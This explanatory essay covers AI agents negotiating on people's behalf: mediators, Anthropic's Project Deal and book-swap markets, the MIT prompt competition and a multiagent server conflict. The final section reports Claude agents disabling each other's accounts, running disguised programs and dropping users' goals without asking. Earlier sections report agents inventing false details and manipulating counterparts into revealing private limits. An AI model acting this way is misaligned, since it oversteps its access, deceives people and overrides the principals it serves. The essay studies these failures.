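Game theorists developed mediators in the 2000s for problems such as routing traffic. In one early design, the mediator chooses the best joint outcome if everyone delegates. If anyone refuses, it uses the players that delegated to punish those that did not. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the drawback with a restaurant booking service. If one diner chooses a restaurant independently, the mediator sends everyone else to the same restaurant, and they all suffer from the crowding.

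Their alternative, the Pareto Mediator, never uses delegating players as punishers. Each player submits an action and decides whether to delegate. If at least two delegate, the mediator does the following:

1. It works out what each delegating player would get from the submitted actions.
2. It keeps the other players' actions fixed and looks for new actions for the delegating players that leave none of them worse off than in step 1.
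3. It chooses the actions that give the delegating players the highest total payoff.

If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator has both cooperate, so each gets 2 points instead of 1. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because any other outcome would give the defector fewer points. A player can therefore submit "defect" and delegate without any risk of being exploited.

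With two players, delegating is weakly dominant, which means it is never worse than submitting the same action without delegating and is sometimes better. The mediator changes nothing if the other player does not delegate, and step 2 guarantees that neither player is worse off if both delegate.

The guarantee can fail with three players. Suppose each has one point in a public goods game that multiplies contributions by 1.8, so each contributed point returns 0.6 to every player. All three submit "keep". If they all delegate, the mediator has them all contribute, and each gets 1.8. If only two delegate, the mediator still has those two contribute, because that raises their payoffs from 1 to 1.2. The third player keeps its point and gets 2.2, so it does better by not delegating. A CoopEval mediator can prevent this by having players contribute only if all three delegate.

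McAleer and colleagues tested their mediator on simple learning programs. In a game where two players had to clean a river so that apples would grow, the players learned to always delegate to the Pareto Mediator but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. In a restaurant simulation, the Pareto Mediator did almost as well as a central planner when the booking service had good information about what diners liked. When that information was poor, the mediator did better than the planner because diners could refuse to delegate.

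A mediator therefore needs good information about what the principals want. Business rivals might not want to share this information, and might gain by misreporting it.

### Who would enforce the agreement

In CoopEval, the program that ran the games also collected the payments and carried out the mediator's plan, so no model could sign a contract and then refuse to pay. Outside the experiment, people and organisations would need someone to observe what each AI representative did, decide whether it broke the agreement, and collect the fine.

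A court can do this for companies, but a lawsuit would cost more than many small deals are worth. A marketplace could hold a deposit from each side and deduct fines from it. Both sides would then have to trust the marketplace, which has interests of its own. A smart contract could transfer the money automatically, but someone would still have to report whether the goods arrived.

The parties could also punish each other, but each would prefer that someone else do it. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, players could join a group whose members could spend a token to make another member lose three or gain one. The models that contributed most used rewards far more than punishments. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini punished almost as often as it rewarded and averaged 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each player would get if nobody contributed. Each punishment destroyed four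 tokens in total, which probably explains much of the loss.

The two mechanisms that did best in CoopEval's mixed population also depend most on an outside enforcer. Repetition only requires the same parties to meet again and recognise each other, but it achieved much less in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma.

CoopEval also made it easy to design a good contract, because the games had between two and four actions and every player knew all the payoffs. A fine deters cheating only if it is larger than the gain from defecting, and a real principal may keep that gain secret, as the rice buyer does with its limit. A very large fine may discourage an honest party from signing, if it fears breaking the agreement by accident or being falsely accused.

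Cooperation that benefits the players may also harm other people. In the Traveler's Dilemma, CoopEval counts two sellers as fully cooperative when both keep their price at 5, although their customers would be better off if the sellers undercut each other. Tewolde and colleagues warn that people could use these mechanisms for collusion.

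## Project Deal and the book exchange: Claude trading for real people

CoopEval's models played for points in games with a few possible moves. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which versions of Claude, its AI model, traded belongings of the company's employees, including a snowboard, a broken folding bike and 19 ping-pong balls. The agents made many trades, but the gains were uneven. A stronger model got better prices for the person it represented, and people with the weaker model showed little sign of noticing.

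### How the market worked

For one week in December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office took part, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the person had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers shaped the standing instructions for that person's agent, which was also Claude.

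The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. A program gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal, all in ordinary language. Nobody could step in once trading had begun, and the agents never asked their principals to approve a price. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way in the real world.

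Four separate versions of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Anthropic honoured the deals from only one market, an all-Opus one, and did not say which until participants had answered a survey about all four. The agents in that market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The owners then met and exchanged the goods.

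The differences between Opus and Haiku were therefore observed in markets where nobody carried out the deals. The agents bargained in the same way as in the real market, but nobody lost money because Haiku represented them.

### What the stronger model gained

Participants completed about two more deals with Opus as their agent than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in about 5.4 of the honoured deals, counting both purchases and sales. Items offered by Opus were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

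Accounts of the experiment can give very different figures for the price advantage, because Anthropic made several comparisons:

| Difference in price | What it compares | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seller gets $3.64 more | The same item, sold by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other | 44 items |
| Seller gets $2.68 more | Opus and Haiku as sellers, allowing for the item and the buyer's model | 782 deals across all four markets |
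| Buyer pays $2.45 less | Opus and Haiku as buyers, allowing for the item and the seller's model | The same 782 deals |
| $24.18 against $18.63 | Average price when Opus sold to Haiku, and when Opus sold to Opus | Averages that do not compare the same items |
| $65 against $38 | A broken folding bike, sold by Opus and by Haiku to the same buyer | One item |

The French technology site Clubic quotes the $3.64 figure, which is easy to understand but, unlike the $2.68 figure, doesn't adjust for which model was buying. The fourth row shows a gap of $5.55, more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model. Some of that gap may come from differences in the goods traded in the two groups of deals.

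The bike is an unusually striking example, and a lab-grown ruby is another. Opus asked $60 for the ruby, and several interested agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked only $40 and let a buyer bargain the price down to $35, so part of its disadvantage came from its lower opening price.

The average item sold for $20.05, so an advantage of about $2.50 is roughly an eighth of the price. Even the more careful estimates may overstate how much better Opus bargains, because Opus may also have found better trading opportunities. Both would still be reasons for a principal to prefer Opus.

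### Losing without noticing

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so a 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Clubic reports these averages as fairness scores out of 7, which makes them look mediocre.

The average could also be near 4 even if participants noticed every unfair deal. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's losses as a buyer would push the ratings one way and its losses as a seller would push them the other, so the two would roughly cancel out in the average.

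The participants also ranked their complete results from the four markets, which is a better test. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred their Opus result. The survey is therefore too small to show whether people with Haiku noticed their disadvantage.

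Real customers would find it even harder to notice that their agent was weaker. Participants saw all four of their results side by side, while someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 would normally never learn that another agent could have got $65. Principals can't switch to a better model if they can't tell which one is better, which weakens the assumption in Tewolde and colleagues' calculation that the models with the highest payoffs become more common. Published tests covering many deals could help principals choose, because an advantage of $2.50 is hard to see in a single sale but clear in an average.

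Unequal access could make the problem worse. According to Clubic, OpenAI offers its personal agents, called dots, only to subscribers on two of its paid plans. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who studies negotiation between AI agents, sees a benefit for people who could never afford a professional negotiator, but warns that existing advantages could grow if the best agents go mainly to the wealthy.

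### Tough instructions made little difference

Some participants wanted their agents to bargain hard, including one who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A different participant wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more. But these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average, and once Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell.

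The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept up the act throughout the market. However, participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for toughness may have differed from other participants in ways the analysis did not account for. Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that the way people prompt their agents does affect the results. The evidence that a better model helps is stronger, because Anthropic assigned the models at random.

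### Finding gains and dividing them

A market can be good at finding worthwhile trades and still divide the gains unequally. The price differences affect only how the buyer and seller split the gains. When Opus sold the bike for $65 instead of $38, the seller received $27 more, all of it from the buyer, so the total gain stayed the same, as in the rice sale.

So if both sides switch to a better model, their advantages mostly cancel out. Replacing Haiku with Opus raises the price by $2.68 on the seller's side and lowers it by $2.45 on the buyer's side, a net increase of 23 cents. Suppose that using Opus costs an extra $1 per deal, paid to the company that sells the models. The two sides then face a Prisoner's Dilemma. After the fee, a seller who upgrades gains $1.68 and a buyer who upgrades gains $1.45, whatever the other side does, but if both upgrade, the seller ends up 77 cents worse off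 than if neither had, and the buyer $1.23 worse off.

That calculation leaves out any extra trades that better agents would find. The extra deals that Opus made could be new trades or trades that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 were in the all-Opus market that Anthropic honoured, and the other three markets averaged about 199 each. Two of those three included Haiku agents, so there is no clear sign that Haiku reduced the total number of trades.

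A deal also doesn't always benefit the principal. One agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had guessed his taste so accurately, but a person would probably not have bought the same board twice.

Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One plausible reason is that the agents saved them effort. In a chapter on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to dramatically reduce transaction costs, such as the time it takes to find a buyer and agree on a price. Few people would spend an evening selling 19 ping-pong balls, so an agent could create a small gain from a trade that would otherwise not happen. But the agent may make worse decisions than its principal would have made.

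### The book exchange

Anthropic ran a more controlled experiment in 2026 and published it that September as *Project Swap*. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read in a chat of about five minutes, and sent an agent to trade with the others. There were 201 participants, according to Clubic. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

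Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could measure how well each agent understood the person it represented. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that people gave these rankings to their agents, but according to Anthropic, the rankings were for scoring and the agents had to work out people's tastes from the chat.

Agents ranked pairs of the ten books in the same order as their principals 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But a useful swap needs two people who each prefer the other's book. If each agent judges its own side of a proposed swap correctly 61% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are correct only about 37% of the time.

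The agents traded well with the information they had. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, which is a vertical problem in the 2020 agenda's terms. More skilful bargaining would not have solved it, but a longer interview might have.

Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure that everyone went home with a book. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Software agents suit this kind of experiment because human negotiators would remember the previous attempt.

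Ruthless agents did slightly better for their principals, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. Using Opus instead of Haiku improved results by 0.12. As in Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

Clubic adds that these scores came from Claude's ranking of the books, not the participants' own, so a high score means an agent got a book Claude expected its principal to like. Since Claude's rankings often disagreed with the participants', they may have benefited less from the stronger model than the 0.12 suggests.

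The more cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones, sometimes deliberately, so that everyone would get something. Their principals lost very little by this on average, and it may have increased the total benefit if someone else would otherwise have got nothing. But the 0.02 is only the difference between what the two kinds of agent got for their own principals. To find out whether cooperation helped everyone, one would have to compare a market of only ruthless agents with a market of only cooperative ones.

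### Friendly markets with small stakes

Both experiments used only Anthropic's staff. The participants in Project Deal were volunteers with $100 from their employer to spend and, as colleagues, good reasons to stay on friendly terms. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive. People negotiating a salary or a lease have more to lose, and a company on the other side may set up its agent to exploit theirs.

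In Project Deal, Claude represented both sides of every trade, so the results don't show how Claude would do against another company's model, which might have different bargaining habits or use tactics that Claude doesn't expect.

Anthropic sells both Opus and Haiku, so it benefits if people believe that a more powerful model pays for itself. Independent replications are desirable for this reason, although the company published its statistical methods and several results that were not statistically significant. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues that reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiating ability.

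Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market with AI agents on both sides, suggests that larger markets may work less well. The most capable models produced good results for participants in ideal conditions, but did worse as the market grew. The problems included manipulation and a bias towards faster responses.

### Loyalty to the principal

According to Realtid, the researchers behind the book exchange compare AI agents with lawyers and brokers, who are bound by rules about what they owe their clients. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The 61% match shows why the second test would be useful, because an agent can consistently act on a mistaken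 idea of what its client wants.

An agent can be loyal without being selfish. The employee who wanted his colleagues to think he was nice had himself decided that a good price was not his only goal, so an agent that bargained gently for him was loyal. An agent is less clearly loyal when its developer tells it to accept a worse book for the sake of other people. The loss in the book exchange was small, but a tenant might object to an agent that accepted a higher rent because its developer wanted landlords to do well too.

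The same issue arises when an agent buys something for itself. One participant in Project Deal told her agent that it could buy itself a present for less than $5, and it chose the ping-pong balls. This was harmless because she had given the agent permission to spend her money on itself.

An agent can also harm its principal by saying too much. The cowboy's agent announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike. All the participants had the same budget, so this revealed little, but in an ordinary sale the seller would have learned how high a price to try for.

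### Honesty to the other side

An agent can keep its principal's price limit private and still be honest. But claiming a false limit may get a better price, so requiring agents to get the best possible deal could conflict with requiring them to tell the truth.

Agents in Project Deal sometimes said false things for no obvious purpose. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online, and sees such inventions as a risk if people use agents like these without further safeguards. The imaginary move harmed nobody, but an invented detail about the condition of a bike could have misled the buyer and left the seller to deal with the complaint.

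An agent also has to judge how far to believe what it is told. If it trusts everyone, it is easy to exploit, for instance with hidden instructions that get it to reveal private information. But it may turn down good deals if it trusts nobody.

### Authority and approval

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". In October, the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) that the company was consulting law firms. According to NDTV Profit's account of the article, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes. The company is trying to develop what it calls "negotiating norms".

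The Insider, a Russian news outlet, lists questions that Anthropic is considering, including how insistent an agent should be, when it should ask its user for confirmation and how far it should trust other agents. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, so these details come from unnamed sources, and the company may not adopt any of the ideas.

One idea is a signed document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic compares this with a mandate in French law, by which one person authorises another to act in their name. The representative may not act outside the mandate. But the law was written for people, not AI agents, and it is still unsettled whether a deal that exceeds an agent's instructions would bind the principal, and who would pay if it didn't.

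A signed document could also make agreements easier to reach, because the other side could check that the agent had authority to make its offer. The document would have to leave out the principal's price limit, because the other side could exploit it.

Asking for approval is the simplest protection against an agent's mistakes. One question to the principal would probably have stopped the agent from buying the second snowboard. But agents that ask about everything save people little time, so an agent could ask only about deals above a certain value. The median price in Project Deal was $12, so a $12 limit would have let about half the deals go ahead without approval.

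Requiring the principal's approval also affects the bargaining. An agent's acceptance isn't a commitment if its principal can still reject the deal, so the other side may hold back its best offer or look for another buyer while it waits. Letting the agent commit its principal at once makes the deal more reliable, but the principal is then bound by the agent's mistakes. A workable rule might be to give the agent full authority within clear limits and to disclose those limits to the other side, except the limit on price.

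## The MIT negotiation competition: which tactics win

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference to prices. A much larger experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) kept the model the same and varied only the instructions. In February 2025, people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found that agents with friendly instructions did better overall. They reached more deals but tended to get worse terms in them.

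### How the competition worked

The organisers borrowed the format from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited experts to submit strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and ran the strategies against each other. The 278 people who entered the MIT competition wrote their strategies in ordinary language. About 31% had considerable or extensive negotiating experience, and 19% had no background in computer science. All their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

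In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. Entrants saw their results and could revise their prompts. The final round had 197 agents, some of them from new entrants. They negotiated the price of a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in every scenario, and its prompt had to work for either side. This version of the study covers 180,098 negotiations. Liang and Xu give slightly higher totals, 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers, for the version published in 2026.

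Agents earned credit for their own result, the two sides' combined result, the impression they made on the other agent, and how few messages they needed. In the furniture sales, an agent's own result was how much better the price was than its next-best option. In the contract negotiations, each side could earn up to 3,500 points, and got 500 if there was no deal.

### Trading one issue for another

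When a buyer and a seller negotiate only the price of a chair, the seller loses whatever the buyer saves. A contract has several terms, and the two sides may care about different ones. Suppose a tenant and a landlord have to settle the rent and the length of the lease. The tenant gets up to 80 points for a low rent and up to 20 for a short lease. The landlord gets up to 20 points for a high rent and up to 80 for a long lease.

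| Result | Tenant | Landlord | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium rent, medium lease | 40 + 10 = 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 100 |
| Low rent, long lease | 80 + 0 = 80 | 0 + 80 = 80 | 160 |
| Low rent, medium lease | 80 + 10 = 90 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 130 |
| No deal | 20 | 45 | 65 |

Splitting both issues evenly gives each side 50. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, both get 80. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling.

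The tenant could try to do even better by insisting on a low rent and a medium lease. The tenant would then gain 10 points and the landlord would lose 40, so the total would fall by 30. This deal would also be worse for the landlord than no deal, so the landlord would walk away and the tenant would end up with 20.

The tenant may not know what the landlord can get elsewhere. If the landlord would certainly accept the trade worth 80 each, demanding 90 is better for the tenant only if the demand has more than a six in seven chance of success. Claiming a larger share can therefore reduce the total, the chance of a deal, or both.

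Finding the trade requires some openness. If the tenant admits that the rent matters most, the landlord can suggest a low rent in return for a long lease. But the landlord can also use that admission to demand something extra for lowering the rent. So private information is a problem even when neither side doubts that a deal exists.

### What warmth and assertiveness achieved

Vaccaro and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (assertiveness and firm advocacy of one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings largely matched the model's.

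The table uses their estimates to show how much 50 extra points on each scale changed an agent's own result. "Unclear" means the change was not statistically significant.

| Scenario | Warmer, all negotiations | Warmer, completed deals | More assertive, all negotiations | More assertive, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chair | +$3 | Unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
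| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | Unclear | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | Unclear | Unclear |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals in all four scenarios. Agents agreed in 75% of the table negotiations, 69% of the job negotiations, 68% of the chair negotiations and 63% of the rental negotiations. The two sides together got nearly 5,500 points from a completed rental contract, but 1,000 from a failed negotiation.

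Warmth also raised the joint gain in both contract scenarios, but only by preventing failed negotiations; it had no clear effect on the total in completed deals. Assertive prompts lowered that total by a statistically significant but tiny amount, less than 20 points for a 50-point difference in the score. The competition is therefore good evidence that tactics affect whether the sides reach a deal, but much weaker evidence that they affect how well the sides trade one issue for another.

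Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end in deadlock. The word "aggressive" fits cold prompts better than dominant ones, because dominance had no clear effect on the chance of a deal in any scenario. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose prompt told it to be ruthless and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to get much for itself.

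Another agent, Therapist 2.0, showed that an agent could use warmth as a bargaining style without being generous. Its instructions were to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It got good results for itself and for both sides jointly, and it left a good impression.

These comparisons are limited because entrants chose their own prompts, and the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. The figures for completed deals are especially hard to interpret, because a warm agent may close difficult deals that a cold agent would have abandoned. This would lower the warm agent's average terms even if it never conceded more. Together, warmth and dominance explained about 1% or less of the variation in agents' own results from one negotiation to the next.

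Many entrants apparently expected toughness to win. The 157 people who entered both rounds wrote less warm and more assertive prompts, on average, after seeing the first results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure caused the change. But colder prompts tended to hurt the agent's own principal too, unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the change looks more like a mistake than a social dilemma.

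### Preparation and manipulation

The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on preparation. According to MIT Sloan, its prompt made the model work through its role, its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before bargaining. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the prompt with the most points in the two contract scenarios took this approach and also had the model hide its reasoning from the other side. That prompt ranked in the top 1–2% for joint gain and second for the impression it made, so a high score did not have to come at the other side's expense.

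One of the most successful agents at claiming value manipulated its counterparts into revealing private information, including what they were prepared to offer, and then used it against them. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% for the impression it made, which lowered its overall ranking under the competition's scoring. Outside the competition, a principal who expected never to deal with the other side again might not care about making a bad impression.

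Manipulation can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. The tenant and the landlord can find their trade only if they exchange some information, but a principal who fears manipulation may tell their representative as little as possible. One precaution is to keep the price limit in a separate program that checks each proposed deal, so that the language model cannot reveal it.

### Why models fail to use what they know

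The competition used only one small model, but research from 2026 suggests that some of its problems remain in better ones. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at the software company Salesforce tested whether models can take advantage of knowing what the other side wants. They had copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty.

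In some negotiations, one side or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Payoffs ran from 0, the worst deal a side could accept, to 1, its ideal deal. With no lists, buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45. When only the seller had a list, the buyer's average rose to 0.72 and the seller's fell to 0.40. Each condition had 100 negotiations, so the seller's loss could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the list helped.

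The models' written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, often early in the negotiation, but sellers then moved towards what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. A seller that gave up its preferred car model or interior got about the same price as a seller that got the one it wanted. In the rental example, this would be like the landlord agreeing to the low rent without asking for the long lease.

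Opening offers mattered more than they should have. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price either side proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the importance of price to the buyer or seller hardly did. Psychologists call this anchoring. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found a related weakness in the models, which fixed on the extremes of the zone of possible agreement, whatever their bargaining power.

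Sharing information did bring some joint benefit. When both sides had lists, their deals were closer to the Pareto frontier, at an average distance of 0.053 instead of 0.084. Cosentino and colleagues then required each model to name a concession and a demand before every offer, but the deals came no closer to the frontier. Among informed pairs, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. This rise may be due to chance, since two sets of negotiations with identical instructions and no lists had failure rates of 13% and 5%.

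### Agreement is not the same as efficiency

In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the models almost always reached a deal. Liang and Xu compared the results with a Bayesian benchmark, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and revises those beliefs by the rules of probability after every offer. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the models achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint gain. The most capable models reached 98.9% and the least capable 91.0%, although the most capable took longer (3.25 rounds compared with 2.75). Most of the shortfall therefore depends on how much each extra round costs.

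A high agreement rate can also include bad deals. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes another experiment, in which an agent with a $500 budget agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone. A simple program that rejects loss-making or unaffordable contracts would prevent such errors with any model.

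Instructions also affected how the two sides divided the gain. A principal can tell its representative to act as if delay would do little harm, even when it would do a lot. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the level of patience in the instructions explained 90% of the variation in shares that the study's design could account for. This is another way to claim a larger share, with a similar risk. If both principals do this, neither may gain an advantage, and the longer negotiation could hurt both.

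### Whether classical guarantees survive

Economists have designed procedures that reward honest behaviour. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is never worse than any other bid. If an item is worth $10 to a bidder and the best rival bid is $8, bidding $10 wins it for $8, a gain of $2 that a bid of $7 would miss. If the best rival bid is $11, bidding $12 wins the item at a loss of $1.

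Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two language models in an auction of this type, 30 times each. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so only once but usually came close. The item still always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the small errors did not worsen the joint result. But the theorem proves only that honest bidding is the best choice, so a designer still has to test whether a particular model will bid honestly.

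The study also tested bargaining with fixed rules for making and answering offers. Every negotiation under these rules ended in agreement, compared with about 97% and 93% for the two models in free conversation. With 30 trials per condition, the difference is only one or two negotiations. A further test, in which three parties had to divide resources fairly, almost always failed to produce a usable result, so the study gives no reason to assume that success with two parties carries over to three.

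These questions matter in practice because companies are already adopting common standards for how agents communicate. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, specifies how agents exchange messages and hand over tasks, but it does not check whether a negotiation produces a good deal. Albayaydh and Zhao propose adding a program that checks each message against the rules of the procedure before the other side receives it. In their trials, this made both models' results less variable.

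### When the counterpart is an AI system

People often recognise a request for confidential information as inappropriate. Language models learn to follow instructions, which Walsh notes can leave them open to manipulation unless developers build in resistance. A trick that works on one copy of a model may also work against every company that uses that model, whereas one that fools a human negotiator may fail on the next.

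People know they should prepare for a negotiation, but they run out of time or patience. An AI representative can go through the same checklist before each of a thousand small deals. If the opposing model is publicly available, the representative can also practise against copies of it to look for openings or phrases that get better terms.

Politeness seems to matter in both cases. The competition's agents did not put up with endless rudeness, partly because their instructions told them they could walk away, though Jared Curhan, the MIT professor who led the competition, says many people assume a machine will tolerate it. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may have to stay whatever happens. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so another model might respond less to a friendly tone.

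Evidence on how well AI representatives negotiate against people is still mixed. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* claims that its own agents outperform trained business students. In *LLM Rationalis?*, people adapted to the situation and to their opponent better than the models did. The MIT competition also had people negotiate against its agents, but the 2025 paper reports that this part was unfinished after 1,550 negotiations.

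The competition tested only single encounters, with no memory of earlier ones. If a supplier and a buyer dealt with each other every month, warmth might become more valuable, because a good relationship leads to future deals. It might instead become less valuable, because the other side could judge a representative by its past behaviour rather than its tone.

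## Agents with clashing instructions on a shared computer system

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents with clashing instructions shared a server. Unlike the agents in the MIT competition, who knew they were negotiating with someone, these agents did not know at first that the others existed. They sabotaged one another before they tried to reach an agreement. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for dangerous behaviour, published the results on 13 August 2026 and called the conflict a "turf war".

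### Three agents and one server

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth virtual machine, which the agents shared, held a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server). One agent had instructions to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. The agents had enough control over the shared machine to remove each other's work and access. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

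Anthropic doesn't describe the user or users who gave the agents their instructions. They could be three clients with different wishes, or one manager who gave contradictory orders by mistake.

### How the conflicts ended

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised some of these programs.

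Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up. A run counted as a truce only if all three agents agreed to stop or to settle the question some other way. The remaining runs had no settlement.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

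The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because Anthropic counts some runs as truces even though one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. This happened with both Mythos models. Anthropic concludes that a model better at carrying out tasks isn't necessarily better at coordinating, and may simply use force sooner.

The agents had no built-in way to talk to each other, so they left messages in text files and in the notes attached to code changes. In many of the successful runs, they apologised, removed their hostile programs, explained that their instructions clashed and asked for a person to step in.

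In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which programming language performed best. One Rust agent proposed the tournament because it expected Rust to win, and reasoned that it should not appear to choose measures that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and handed over the project. A rule can sound neutral and still favour whoever proposes it, as with the two companies that disagreed about a fair technical standard.

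*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that two of the three users did not get what they asked for. They might have preferred this to a server that nobody could use, but the agents gave up the users' goals without asking them.

### How defence can look like attack

A conflict like this can start without any hostile intent. Suppose the Rust agent installs its version and later finds Go running in its place. It doesn't know about the Go agent, so it takes the change for a fault and reinstalls its version. The Go agent then sees its work disappear and does the same. After a few rounds, the agents begin to suspect sabotage rather than a fault. To protect its work, one agent sets up a program that automatically removes any competing version. The others now find their work being deleted, which confirms their suspicion and gives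 them a reason to hide their programs or attack that agent's account.

International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself look like aggression to the other. The word "paranoid" in the headline of TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* is only partly fair. The agents were right that someone was undoing their work but wrong about the motive, because the others were also just following their instructions.

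### A clash of interests or a failure to recognise another principal

The instructions clashed because the service could end up in only one of the three languages. But each user would presumably prefer a working service in any language to a server where three agents keep deleting one another's work. The situation resembles the game of Chicken. In one run, Mythos Preview considered removing the other agents' access. It noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless conflict that would make the service unusable.

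An agent that suspects a fault will try to repair it, and one that suspects an attack will defend itself. An agent that realises the changes come from another user's instructions still faces a clash, but it has a reason to negotiate or to ask which user should decide. In the successful runs, agents realised this before they stopped escalating. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worse because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. It also thinks that agents need better judgement about when to stop and defer to a person.

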